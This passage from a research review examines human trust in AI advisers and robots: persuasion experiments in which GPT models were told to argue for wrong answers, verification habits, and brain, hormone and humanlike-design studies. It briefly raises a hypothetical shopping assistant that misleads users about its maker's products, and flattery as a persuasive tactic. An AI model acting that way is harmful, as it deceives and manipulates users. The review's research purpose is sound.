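Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and rated their confidence. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the right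 answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's answer.

Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many participants adopted the AI adviser's answer in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

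| Experiment | People | Feedback | Fifth question | Always right | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 | Yes | One they had right and felt sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 | No | One they had right and felt sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |
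| 4 | 140 | Yes | One they felt sure of, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The rate was 48 per cent for the adviser that had always been wrong and 38 per cent for the one that had always been right, a gap that could easily be chance.

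The 67 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because these people, who had a helpful adviser, gave up a correct answer. In the third experiment, participants had answered the fifth question correctly with about 95 per cent confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Those who followed it had learned the adviser's record accurately, but relied on it in the one case where they should not have.

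Feedback didn't always protect people from a bad adviser either. In the first experiment, 61 per cent followed an adviser after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. Participants were unsure of their own answers, but chance alone would have led only about 40 per cent to switch. People in this group kept relying on the adviser even though they had lost much of their trust in it as measured by a questionnaire, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

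When the adviser that was never right disagreed with people, 56 per cent gave way in the first conversation and 35 per cent in the fourth. If people thought machines were nearly perfect, one would expect trust to collapse rather than decline gradually like this. An adviser that can explain its advice may lose less trust after an error than a model that only outputs a number, or people may have become more forgiving of AI since the aversion studies. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

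### Human advisers and one-line hints

The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser, now GPT-5, with human advisers whom the researchers had also told which answer to defend. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the humans 65 per cent. The AI had an advantage even in the first conversation, before it had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in that conversation, the AI persuaded the participant 83 per cent of the time and the humans 50 per cent.

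Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI advisers, but they compared GPT-5 with lay people. Nearly half the time, the human advisers had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's, and even when they were defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations. Participants also did not know for certain whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those with an AI adviser, 94 per cent guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The 18-point gap therefore shows that the AI was more persuasive, and some of that advantage must come from better arguments.

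A good record made more difference for the AI than for human advisers. In the last conversation, people took the AI's advice 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, and 55 per cent of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. This is some of the best evidence that performance matters more for machines. People may expect a machine to behave consistently, and so treat its past answers as a better guide to its next one. Or the human advisers may have explained even correct answers so badly that a good record did little to persuade people to follow them. An experiment with knowledgeable human advisers would help to decide between these explanations.

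In the third experiment, some participants received only a one-line hint from an "LLM Assistant" stating an answer. With feedback, 25 per cent followed the hint in the last round if earlier hints had been right, and 6 per cent if they had been wrong. People can evidently learn how good a source is without any conversation or rapport, much as they learn whether a fuel gauge works. But conversation was more persuasive overall, at 42 per cent against 17 per cent for hints. Its arguments, its social manner or both could explain the difference. Flattery was the only tactic in the adviser's first message that predicted success, but the researchers did not assign it at random, so it may not have been the cause.

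### What feedback means for the two views

The performance view explains trust well when people learn the truth after each answer. Without feedback, people respond to the performance they *believe* they are getting. If they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, an assistant that is always wrong looks much like one that is always right, so something other than actual performance has to explain how far they follow it. That might be the general reputation of AI, the quality of the argument or the social habits that CASA describes.

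The experiments don't show which of these it is, but they suggest that the two views may suit different situations. A driver whose satnav sends her down a closed road learns about the error within minutes. The woman who bought the antihistamine will notice if it makes her drowsy, but she may never learn whether another brand would have worked better or cost less. The performance view should therefore describe the driver better, while social cues can influence the shopper more.

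Participants without feedback could still partly tell good advice from bad. In the second experiment, they estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, yet they followed all three equally in the last conversation. In earlier rounds they had also resisted false answers more than true ones, mostly on questions where they felt sure, but they didn't conclude that they had a bad adviser.

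The experiments are limited because participants earned nothing for accuracy, the five conversations took place in a single session, and the first three experiments used students. Someone who has used an assistant for a year has had many more chances to notice its mistakes, and would presumably be more careful with money at stake. Feedback in everyday use is also rarely as clear as an on-screen message giving the correct answer.

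### How often people check

Users can create their own feedback by checking answers, so the importance of these results depends partly on how often they check. They say they do so fairly often. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68 per cent of participants said they always check factual content and 52 per cent said they always check numbers. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) gave more moderate answers. Their mean rating for their habit of double-checking was 3.4, just above the middle of the scale, and they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

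Records of behaviour suggest less checking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7 per cent of these exchanges, including with questions such as "Are you sure?", which only send the user back to the same source. The chats also gave users little to inspect, as almost a third of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent contained a web address.

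When an assistant shows its sources, most people don't open them. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT's users clicked on about 12 per cent of references and hovered over about 22 per cent, and no other system had higher rates. Users were still highly satisfied with systems whose references were less accurate.

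An average can hide large differences in how often people check AI answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) let people check six answers against sources outside the AI, and the two most common choices were to check all six (82 people) or none (63). Biswas and Lin also found that scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations, with users questioning about 71 per cent of answers or more in the most sceptical tenth of longer ones. The amount of feedback can therefore range from almost none to a good deal, depending on the person or the task.

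The kind of output may matter too. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts when Claude had produced output such as a document or code. They may question work less when it looks finished, but they may also have tested the code elsewhere. Chat records leave out checks made outside the chat, so they understate checking, while surveys probably overstate it.

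Checking doesn't always indicate distrust. A careful accountant checks the figures of a colleague she trusts completely. People may also fail to check more because they can't than because they trust the answer. In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, a survey of 129 people on its courses, the biggest barrier to checking was a lack of expertise in the subject. People often consult an assistant because they don't know the answer, which also makes its errors hard to spot.

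### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Some philosophers go further than the psychologists and hold that people cannot trust machines, only rely on them as they rely on a shelf. For these philosophers, the difference shows when something goes wrong. The philosopher Annette Baier used the example of Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been annoyed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never undertaken to be their clock. A friend who had promised to wake them and then slept in could have betrayed them.

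On this argument, a machine can disappoint its users but never betray them. People's feelings partly fit this view. In Schniter and colleagues' trust game, players were less angry when a robot returned little money than when a person did.

One reply is that the argument is about what should be called "trust" and doesn't explain the behaviour. Whether philosophers call the unquestioning attitude in *Caveat usor* trust or reliance, they still have to explain why people maintain it towards an adviser that is always wrong.

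A second reply is that the people behind a machine can betray its users. The advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues gave false answers because the researchers had instructed them to. After the first experiment, participants whose adviser was never right rated the likelihood that its false statements were honest errors at a mean of 5.7 out of 7, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. They knew that it was often wrong, but not whether it was faulty or had been told to mislead them.

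Defenders of the distinction can answer that the betrayer in such a case is whoever gave the instruction, and the machine is only the instrument. That seems right about blame, but it also exposes a gap in the performance view, because users can't tell from a record of right and wrong answers whose interests the wrong ones serve. A shopping assistant that is accurate about everything except the products its maker wants to sell could have an excellent record, and a user who judged it on that record alone would have no reason to look further.

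## What brain and hormone studies show

First players in Schniter and colleagues' trust game sent almost the same amount to a robot as to a person, but we can't tell from the amounts whether they decided in the same way. To find out, researchers have studied people's brains and their levels of *oxytocin*, a hormone best known for its role in childbirth, breastfeeding and social bonding.

### What would count as a shared mechanism

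The idea that people trust machines as they trust people could mean that both kinds of trust involve the same brain regions or the same hormone response. It could also mean that people who readily trust others readily trust machines too, so that someone who is quick to lend money to acquaintances is also happy to ride in a self-driving car.

Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others. People might use the same brain regions to judge humans and machines even if those who trust one do not tend to trust the other. Similarly, people use the same ears to listen to opera and football commentary, but opera lovers aren't especially likely to follow football.

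If the same brain region is active when people deal with a person and with a machine, that doesn't show they treat the machine socially, because the region may do something that isn't social, such as keeping score. CASA predicts, more specifically, that a machine's social cues, such as nods and eye contact, should set off a response that the same advice from the same machine would not set off without them. To show that people also respond to each other this way, researchers would need to compare the machine with a human partner who behaves as it does. Most experiments make only one of these comparisons.

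### Ways of observing the brain and body

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen throughout the brain as a sign of which areas are active. It shows where activity occurs better than when, and participants have to lie still inside a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) also tracks blood oxygen, but only in the brain's outer layer. It uses a light sensor that people can wear on the forehead while they move and talk. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and measures its timing precisely but its location less so. Structural MRI measures the brain's anatomy, such as the density of its grey matter, rather than its activity.

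Researchers can study oxytocin by measuring it in saliva, or by giving some people an oxytocin nasal spray and others a placebo. Only the spray experiment can show that oxytocin changes how people behave. Saliva samples may show that oxytocin is high when trust is low, but they can't show that oxytocin lowers trust, because low trust could instead raise oxytocin.

Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, found only eleven studies that deliberately varied people's trust in a machine and reported where brain activity changed. They left out highly humanlike machines because people may trust those on a different basis. Their review therefore covers few of the machines for which CASA seems most plausible. They also doubt that a pattern found with one technology will hold for another, since people may accept 90 per cent reliability from a diagnostic system but not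 from a car.

### Learning how good an adviser is

In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (2013), Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues used fMRI to scan 25 people as they judged the skill of financial forecasters. On four trials out of five, participants saw a forecaster and bet on whether its next prediction about an imaginary asset would be right. They won $1 for a correct bet and lost $1 for a wrong one. They saw each of the four human forecasters as a photograph of a face and each of the four algorithms as an abstract pattern. The researchers had set each forecaster's accuracy in advance, at between 30 and 70 per cent, so that people and algorithms performed alike.

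As participants learned how good each forecaster was, activity in several brain regions followed their estimates of its skill. Two of these regions, the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the temporoparietal junction (on the side of the brain, towards the back), belong to the mentalising network, which is often active when people think about other minds. Boorman and colleagues found no region that responded differently to estimates of a person's skill and of an algorithm's, as one would expect if people judge both by a shared mechanism.

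However, when a prediction matched what the participants would probably have said themselves, they gave a person more credit than an algorithm for being right and blamed a person less for being wrong. They seem to have thought that a mistake they would have made too was reasonable, but only if a human made it. Activity in two frontal regions reflected this difference. Eller (2013), in *Assessing others*, quotes the lead researcher as saying that the same regions were involved for people and algorithms, "but they were used differently".

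This is good evidence about how people judge *ability*, but Boorman and colleagues point out that learning about someone's intentions may work differently. Participants also didn't have to trust any of the forecasters. A forecaster that was right 30 per cent of the time was as useful as one right 70 per cent of the time, because participants could bet against it. With only 25 people, the study could also have missed a small difference between the brain's responses to humans and algorithms.

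### Losing influence through bad advice

*Advice Taking from Humans and Machines* (Goodyear, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which people did have to decide whether to follow advice. While in an fMRI scanner, 24 participants searched X-ray images of luggage for knives. The researchers described the adviser as a human expert to half of them and as an expert machine to the other half. Each participant started with $40 and lost 30 cents for every wrong answer.

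The advice was right 60 per cent of the time for both groups. It never missed a knife, but it recommended searching nine out of ten bags, although only half of all the bags contained a knife. A third group of ten people did the task without advice and did better than either of the other groups.

Goodyear and colleagues expected the machine to lose more influence than the human as false alarms mounted, but they found the opposite. In the second half of the experiment, people accepted less bad advice from the human than from the machine. The evidence for that difference is weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.040 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 cutoff. But the change from the first half to the second differed significantly between the groups.

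The participants' ratings suggest a reason. Before the task, they rated the human expert as more reliable than the machine, and much more reliable than the expert turned out to be. Their ratings of the expert's reliability and their trust in the expert then fell. This fits poorly with the theory that people initially expect machines to be nearly perfect, since these participants expected more of the person. It does fit the theory's broader idea that errors most damage trust in whichever adviser people expected most from.

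In the first half, bad advice from the human was associated with more brain activity than bad advice from the machine. The regions included the temporoparietal junction; the precuneus, which often responds when people judge others; and the posterior insula, which helps people sense the state of their own bodies. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that participants were assessing the human's character and drawing on their own bodily feelings. If so, they did this less with the machine, which supports the view that trust in machines is separate from trust in people. However, the strength of the connections between these regions did not correlate with how often people took the advice, so the scans don't show why the human lost influence.

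Some of the brain regions where Goodyear and colleagues found a difference between human and machine advisers were active for both in Boorman and colleagues' study. The tasks may explain this, because tracking someone's successes differs from deciding whether to act on a doubtful warning. Chance may also explain it, because each of Goodyear's participants had only one kind of adviser, and in a group of twelve, one or two unusual brains can noticeably shift the average.

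### A brain signal after an error

EEG is fast enough to follow people's responses from one decision to the next. Jung, Dong and Lee recorded the EEG of 15 people as they supervised six computer agents in a guessing game (*Neural Correlates of Variations in Human Trust in Human-like Machines*, 2019). Three agents had a human face and spoke, and three had a robot's face and beeped. On each turn the agent chose one of two colours, and the participant could accept its choice or overrule it.

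About 0.4 seconds after an agent made a choice, a brain rhythm called theta was stronger than on the previous turn if the agent had just been wrong, and weaker if it had just been right. The pattern did not appear when participants played alone and made their own mistakes, so disappointment at losing points is an unlikely cause. Jung and colleagues interpret the changes as signs of falling and rising trust. The changes were larger with the human-faced agents.

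Yet participants gave the human-faced and robot-faced agents almost the same trust ratings, averaging 3.02 and 3.04. Their brains may have responded to humanlike cues in a way their ratings did not reveal. A simpler explanation is that the human-faced agents also moved their heads, smiled and frowned, which gave participants more to react to. Jung and colleagues also did not measure trust on every turn. They assumed that it rose after a correct choice and fell after a wrong one, which is reasonable, but the rhythm might instead reflect surprise or closer attention.

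### What an active brain region can reveal

Some of these interpretations depend on *reverse inference*. A researcher knows that a brain region becomes active when people think about someone's intentions, sees it become active when they deal with a machine, and concludes that they are thinking about the machine's intentions. The conclusion would follow only if the region did nothing else.

Many brain regions have several functions. As Boorman and colleagues note, parts of the mentalising network are also active when people imagine things, remember past events and find their way around. The more often a region is active in other tasks, the weaker the evidence its activity gives of mentalising. Suppose, using invented figures, that a region is active in 80 per cent of tasks that involve mentalising and 40 per cent of tasks that don't. If a researcher initially thinks a new task is equally likely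 to involve mentalising or not, seeing the region active should raise the odds of mentalising only to two to one. If the region were active in just 10 per cent of other tasks, the odds would be eight to one.

A direct comparison between a human and a machine reduces this problem, because it can reveal a difference in brain activity even if the region's function is uncertain. *Comparison of Human Social Brain Activity During Eye-Contact* reports one such comparison, which used fNIRS. Eye contact with another person increased activity in the right temporoparietal junction and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the side of the forehead, but eye contact with a humanoid robot did not.

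### Whether oxytocin increases trust between people

Hormone studies seem to offer a simpler test. If oxytocin makes people trust both each other and machines, the two kinds of trust probably have something in common. But researchers disagreed for many years about whether oxytocin makes people trust each other.

In 2005, a team led by the economist Ernst Fehr reported that men who had inhaled oxytocin were more trusting in a trust game. Many follow-up experiments produced conflicting results, often because they were small or had changed the original procedure. *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger test with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. The researchers registered their prediction beforehand. Half the men inhaled oxytocin and half a salt solution. Some then played with one of seven people they had just met, much as in the original experiment,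 and others played with a stranger they never saw.

Oxytocin had no effect on trust among men who had met their partners, the group in which Declerck, Fehr and colleagues had expected the largest increase. It did seem to increase trust among men who had not met their partners and had scored low on an earlier questionnaire about general willingness to trust. The researchers had not predicted this second result and advised treating it with caution.

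Vogt, Bengart and colleagues then tested that finding as a prediction in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*. They recruited 359 men with low trust scores and had them play anonymously. According to the University of Zurich's August 2026 announcement, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, those who inhaled oxytocin sent about 15 per cent more money than those who inhaled a placebo. When the researchers added data from an earlier study, for a total of 578 men, the increase was almost 17 per cent.

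Good testing has therefore not supported the popular idea that oxytocin makes people in general more trusting, but it has supported a narrower claim about wary men. Nobody knows how the effect works. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may make people expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. If it works by reducing that fear, it should have less effect on trust in a plain machine, because people don't expect one to want to cheat them.

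### Giving people oxytocin before they deal with machines

De Visser and colleagues (2017) gave men oxytocin or a placebo before they received recommendations from one of several agents, ranging from a plain computer to an animated avatar to a human. *Our Robots, Our Team* summarises the result as greater trust in automated agents and more compliance with them, but the increase appeared only with the avatar. The computer may have offered no social cues for the hormone to act on. That doesn't explain why trust in the human didn't rise, since a human offers the most social cues, although this result is consistent with what Declerck and colleagues found later.

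The avatar result suggests that oxytocin can influence trust in a machine that seems partly human. But the effect appeared in only one of three conditions, and such findings often fail to replicate, as has happened in oxytocin research. The result needs a larger test with a prediction fixed in advance.

*A human tendency to anthropomorphize is enhanced by oxytocin* provides some support. In this experiment, 60 women inhaled oxytocin or a placebo, and the hormone strengthened their tendency to see social meaning in things that aren't social. That could be a step towards trusting or distrusting a machine as one would a person. The experiment is also one of the few on oxytocin to test women. The other oxytocin studies described here tested only men, partly so that researchers could compare their results with earlier ones, and women may respond differently.

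### Whether people who trust others also trust AI

In *Trust toward humans and trust toward artificial intelligence are not associated*, Montag, Klugah-Brown and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who trust others easily also trust AI easily. They studied 90 young men in China, with an average age just under 23. The men completed a standard eight-item scale of trust in other people. They also rated their agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" and their trust in eight products, including Apple's Siri, a self-driving car, the social robot Pepper and four humanlike androids.

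The correlation between trusting people and trusting AI was close to zero. Men who trusted AI in general also tended to trust the individual products, so the questions about AI seem to have measured something consistent. A sample of 90 would usually reveal a correlation of 0.3 but could easily miss one of 0.1, so a weak link remains possible.

Montag and colleagues also used structural MRI to look for links between trust and brain anatomy. Men who trusted people more had slightly less dense grey matter in a set of regions that included the thalamus, deep in the brain, and part of the right frontal cortex. The researchers found no such link for trust in AI. This evidence is too weak to show that trust in people has a biological basis that trust in AI lacks.

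The anatomical pattern accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust in people, and it was the only one of the four patterns linked to that trust. If the four tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 9 per cent of the time. An earlier study of Americans, using a different method of analysis, had linked trust in people to *more* grey matter, and in other regions. Montag and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They also suggest that attitudes to AI may be too new or too changeable to affect the brain's structure.

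The near-zero correlation is the more useful result, though its usefulness depends on what the men had in mind when they answered. None of the products was a modern chatbot. The researchers did not ask how familiar the men were with each product, and most of the men had presumably never met an android. Their ratings may have reflected news stories and films more than experience of relying on a machine. Men who trusted people more also tended to put slightly more trust in androids that looked Asian, but this trend was not statistically significant. If it is real, trust in people and trust in machines may be more closely related when the machines resemble the people someone knows.

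### An animated robot and a motionless one

The most detailed study of these questions is *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026), which compares a robot that used social cues with the same robot without them. The researchers recorded people's brain activity, oxytocin, reported trust and behaviour in a single experiment.

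In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a child-sized humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled the robot, following a script. For half the men, Pepper made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh" while listening. For the other half, it said the same scripted lines but stayed still.

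Each man had three sessions with the robot. A session began with four minutes of casual conversation on a topic such as music or travel. The man then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three objects. Pepper argued for one he had not chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's criticism and could then change his ranking. The researchers counted how often he changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion.

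Pepper behaved well in the first two sessions. In the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked the men to repeat themselves and gave illogical reasons for its advice. The researchers meant these errors to resemble bad manners more than mechanical faults. An fNIRS sensor recorded activity at the front of the brain throughout. The researchers also took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, and asked the men about trust and rapport after each session.

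The errors sharply reduced reported trust whether or not the robot was animated, and they cut Pepper's influence over the men's choices by more than half. The performance view predicts this, and Topoglu and colleagues conclude that reliable performance is the foundation of trust in a robot.

It is less clear whether trust fell further with the animated robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that it fell "faster and more dramatically" than with the motionless one. But in an article for a general audience, *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) write that errors reduced trust and influence with both robots, and that the difference was in how people's brains handled the errors. Their title makes the stronger claim that a friendlier robot loses trust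 faster.

### Rising oxytocin and falling trust

Oxytocin also rose in both groups when the robot made errors. If it were simply a bonding hormone, it should not have risen when a partner became so irritating. Among the men with the animated robot, those whose oxytocin was highest during the errors trusted it least and followed its advice least often. Ayaz and colleagues therefore interpret oxytocin in this setting as a sign of suspicion.

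The brain recordings focused on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to detect uncertainty and broken norms, and the medial prefrontal cortex, which contributes to inferring what others think and feel. When the animated robot made errors, both regions became more active and more closely coordinated. Men with closer coordination tended to have higher oxytocin, those with higher oxytocin tended to report less trust, and those who reported less trust tended to be less influenced by the robot. The researchers found this whole chain only with the animated robot. With the motionless one, even reported trust did not predict what the men did next, according to humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*.

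This pattern is close to what CASA predicts. Both robots used the same script and made the same kinds of error, but only the one with social cues produced linked responses in people's brains, hormones and behaviour. The researchers attribute this to people taking the motionless robot's errors for technical glitches and the animated robot's for rudeness.

The falls in trust and influence are the firmest of these results. Drexel University says the chain from brain to behaviour came from exploratory analyses, and humanoid.guide says the same of the increase in prefrontal activity. In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for patterns in the data instead of testing a prediction made in advance, which makes it easier to find patterns that are due to chance. With only about 25 men per robot, a chain of three correlations could easily appear in one group and not the other by chance.

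The order of the sessions is another problem. The errors came in the third session, so tiredness or two hours of conversation might have caused a change in oxytocin. Topoglu and colleagues checked for this with further analyses in which the order varied and the measurements were better separated in time. The results pointed in the same direction, but the researchers describe the support as small.

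Even if the chain is real, it doesn't show what caused what. The men did not inhale oxytocin, so the hormone may have made them suspicious, suspicion may have raised the hormone, or annoyance may have done both. For the same reason, these results don't contradict the finding that an oxytocin spray makes wary men more trusting. Topoglu (2026), in *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions*, describes oxytocin as a signal of *social salience*, meaning that it accompanies or strengthens attention to whatever is socially important, good or bad. This would explain why it sometimes goes with trust and sometimes with suspicion. But the theory is convenient because it can explain either result after the event, and a better test would be to predict which one will occur.

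Other experiments in Topoglu's dissertation show why the prefrontal activity is hard to interpret. When people worked with a robot on mental tasks, prefrontal activity was higher with the *reliable* robot, which people also trusted more. Topoglu explains this by saying that working towards a shared goal makes people more engaged, whereas conversation makes them notice errors. That is plausible, but it means that higher prefrontal activity alone can't show that someone is responding to rudeness.

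The biggest gap in the Pepper experiment is that it had no rude human for comparison. Drexel University reports that the men's brains responded to the animated robot's errors as they would to a person breaking a social norm, but the researchers compared one robot with another. They inferred the resemblance to human encounters from what the active brain regions usually do, which is a reverse inference. Using a human partner who followed the same script would have tested the resemblance directly.

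The findings may not extend far beyond this setting either. All the participants were men, the researchers used only one type of robot, and the forehead sensor could not reach deeper brain regions involved in social behaviour. The errors were bad manners and bad reasoning in a face-to-face conversation, whereas a smart speaker that politely recommends the wrong antihistamine doesn't break any obvious social rule. One of the researchers, Hasan Ayaz, owns a small share in the company that makes the brain sensors, which is a reason for other laboratories to repeat the work.

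### A lasting disposition and a passing response

Montag and colleagues seem to support the view that trust in machines is separate from trust in people, while Topoglu and colleagues seem to support the view that people treat some machines like people. Both can be right because the questionnaires measured how trusting someone tends to be from month to month, while the Pepper experiment measured how people responded when a particular robot behaved badly.

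Suppose Anna rates her trust in other people at 8 out of 10 and her trust in robots at 3, while Ben rates people at 3 and robots at 8. Anyone who compared their questionnaires would conclude that trusting people and trusting robots are unrelated, or even opposed. Now suppose each of them loses two points of trust in any colleague or animated robot that keeps interrupting. Anna's trust in the robot falls from 3 to 1 and Ben's from 8 to 6. They still disagree about robots as much as before, but both react to a rude robot as they would to a rude person.

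The near-zero correlation is therefore only weak evidence against CASA, because CASA is about how people respond to a machine's social cues, and a questionnaire about Siri and self-driving cars gives them none. Likewise, the Pepper experiment can't show that people who trust others easily will trust robots easily, since that would require comparing each man's trust in the robot with his general trust in people.

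One experiment could test both ideas. Researchers could measure people's trust in humans and in AI, then some weeks later have each person deal with a human partner and an animated robot that make the same errors in the same words. If the mechanism is shared, the people who react most strongly to the rude human should also react most strongly to the rude robot, even if their questionnaires showed no link between the two kinds of trust.

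## Whether humanlike design increases trust

The two rival views of trust in machines could each be right about different machines. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) proposed that which view applies depends on how human a machine seems. They suggested that people judge a plain computer by the standards they keep for machines, but treat an adviser with a face and a social manner more like a person. The Pepper experiment roughly fits this account, since an animated robot's errors set off linked responses that a motionless robot's errors did not.

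The proposal has practical consequences because designers decide how human a machine seems. Making an assistant's advice about antihistamines more accurate takes a lot of work, whereas giving it a name and a chatty manner may take an afternoon. If the chatty manner alone makes people trust the advice more, a company can gain trust the advice doesn't deserve.

### Losing trust more slowly

In three experiments by de Visser and colleagues, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined less when the adviser was more humanlike, and the researchers call this resistance to decline *trust resilience*. The difference between advisers was larger when participants were more uncertain, and it largely disappeared when the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might.

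Trust should fall when advice gets worse, so finding that people kept more trust in the avatar than in the computer doesn't show which group's trust was better calibrated. If trust in the computer roughly matched the quality of its advice, people with the avatar trusted bad advice for too long. But people may have given up on the computer too quickly because they expected it to be nearly perfect, in which case the avatar's face kept people from overreacting.

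If a computer can win back trust by behaving suitably after a mistake, as the finding about repair suggests, its behaviour may affect trust more than its appearance does.

Other experiments have not clearly confirmed the effect. In Goodyear and colleagues' experiment, the human luggage expert lost more influence than the machine did. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* describes a replication in which 60 people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. For each word, participants guessed alone, heard a recommendation, rated their trust in it and then gave a final answer. The advisers' accuracy fell in stages from 100 per cent to zero. Trust fell differently across the advisers, but the researchers found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Every participant worked with all four advisers, which should have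 made differences between them easier to detect, but 60 people is still a small sample.

### A chatbot in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger test in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Across two experiments, 3,500 people in ten countries chatted in their own languages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They talked for four or five minutes about everyday subjects such as food, and all knew they were talking to an AI.

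In the first experiment, 1,100 people used the same chatbot. On rating scales, 68 per cent called it humanlike and 75 per cent called it conscious. But when participants explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 1 in 200 mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (22.5 per cent). Many of those who ticked "conscious" had probably not thought about it before they read the questionnaire.

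For the second experiment, the researchers used these comments to build four versions of the chatbot, which 2,400 people in six countries tried. They varied the chatbot's presentation separately from its manner. The versions with a humanlike presentation had a name such as Alex, a human emoji, informal language, and replies that varied in speed and length. The others had a robot emoji and gave prompt, neutral replies. The versions with a humanlike manner were warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and the task.

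Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot, each starting with 100 points that were worth real money.

People rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points more humanlike than the least humanlike one on a five-point scale. Yet they sent the two versions almost exactly the same amount, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations (*d* = 0.002).

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested for an effect large enough to matter, which they defined as at least a fifth of a standard deviation, or 6 points in the invented example. The data ruled out an effect that large. Self-reported trust in the AI did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

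People did send more messages to the humanlike version than to the least humanlike one, a difference that researchers usually count as small (*d* = 0.25).

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think trust stayed about the same because the humanlike design did not change what people thought of the chatbot's abilities or goals. Ratings of its competence and intelligence did not rise significantly. A user can find Alex more humanlike than a chatbot with a robot emoji and still think both know the same amount about food.

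### What the trust game left out

The experimenters told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this had good reason to send nothing, however friendly the conversation had been. The game therefore tested whether a friendly manner could overcome an explicit warning about the AI's goal. Smart speakers don't come with such a warning, so a friendly manner might have more influence on their users.

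Sending points to a chatbot also differs from believing its advice. Participants had not asked it for help with anything important, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say their results may not extend to medical or financial advice, or to people seeking support in a crisis. These objections apply less to the questionnaire, which asked people how much they trusted the AI and whether they thought its information was correct.

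All four versions also ran on the same fluent model, so even the one with the robot emoji took turns and answered in good sentences. According to CASA, such basic cues are enough to trigger social habits. If the least humanlike chatbot already triggered a social response, a name and an emoji may have added little. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that trust rises steadily with humanness than against CASA.

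Three of the four authors work for Google, which sells conversational AI and might benefit from the finding that humanlike design doesn't inflate trust. They have published their data and the conversations, so others can check the analysis.

### Brazil and Japan

Averaging across countries could hide opposite effects. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, to see it as a friend and to say they trusted it. In Japan, people who used a chatbot that had a humanlike presentation but a factual manner said they trusted it less, and they were less inclined to use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may expect more of them and notice sooner when they seem inauthentic.

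These results are exploratory. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but not a smaller one. The researchers also made 108 comparisons, estimating the effects of three humanlike versions on six outcomes in six countries. Even if humanlike design had no effect, about five of these comparisons would pass the usual test of significance by chance.

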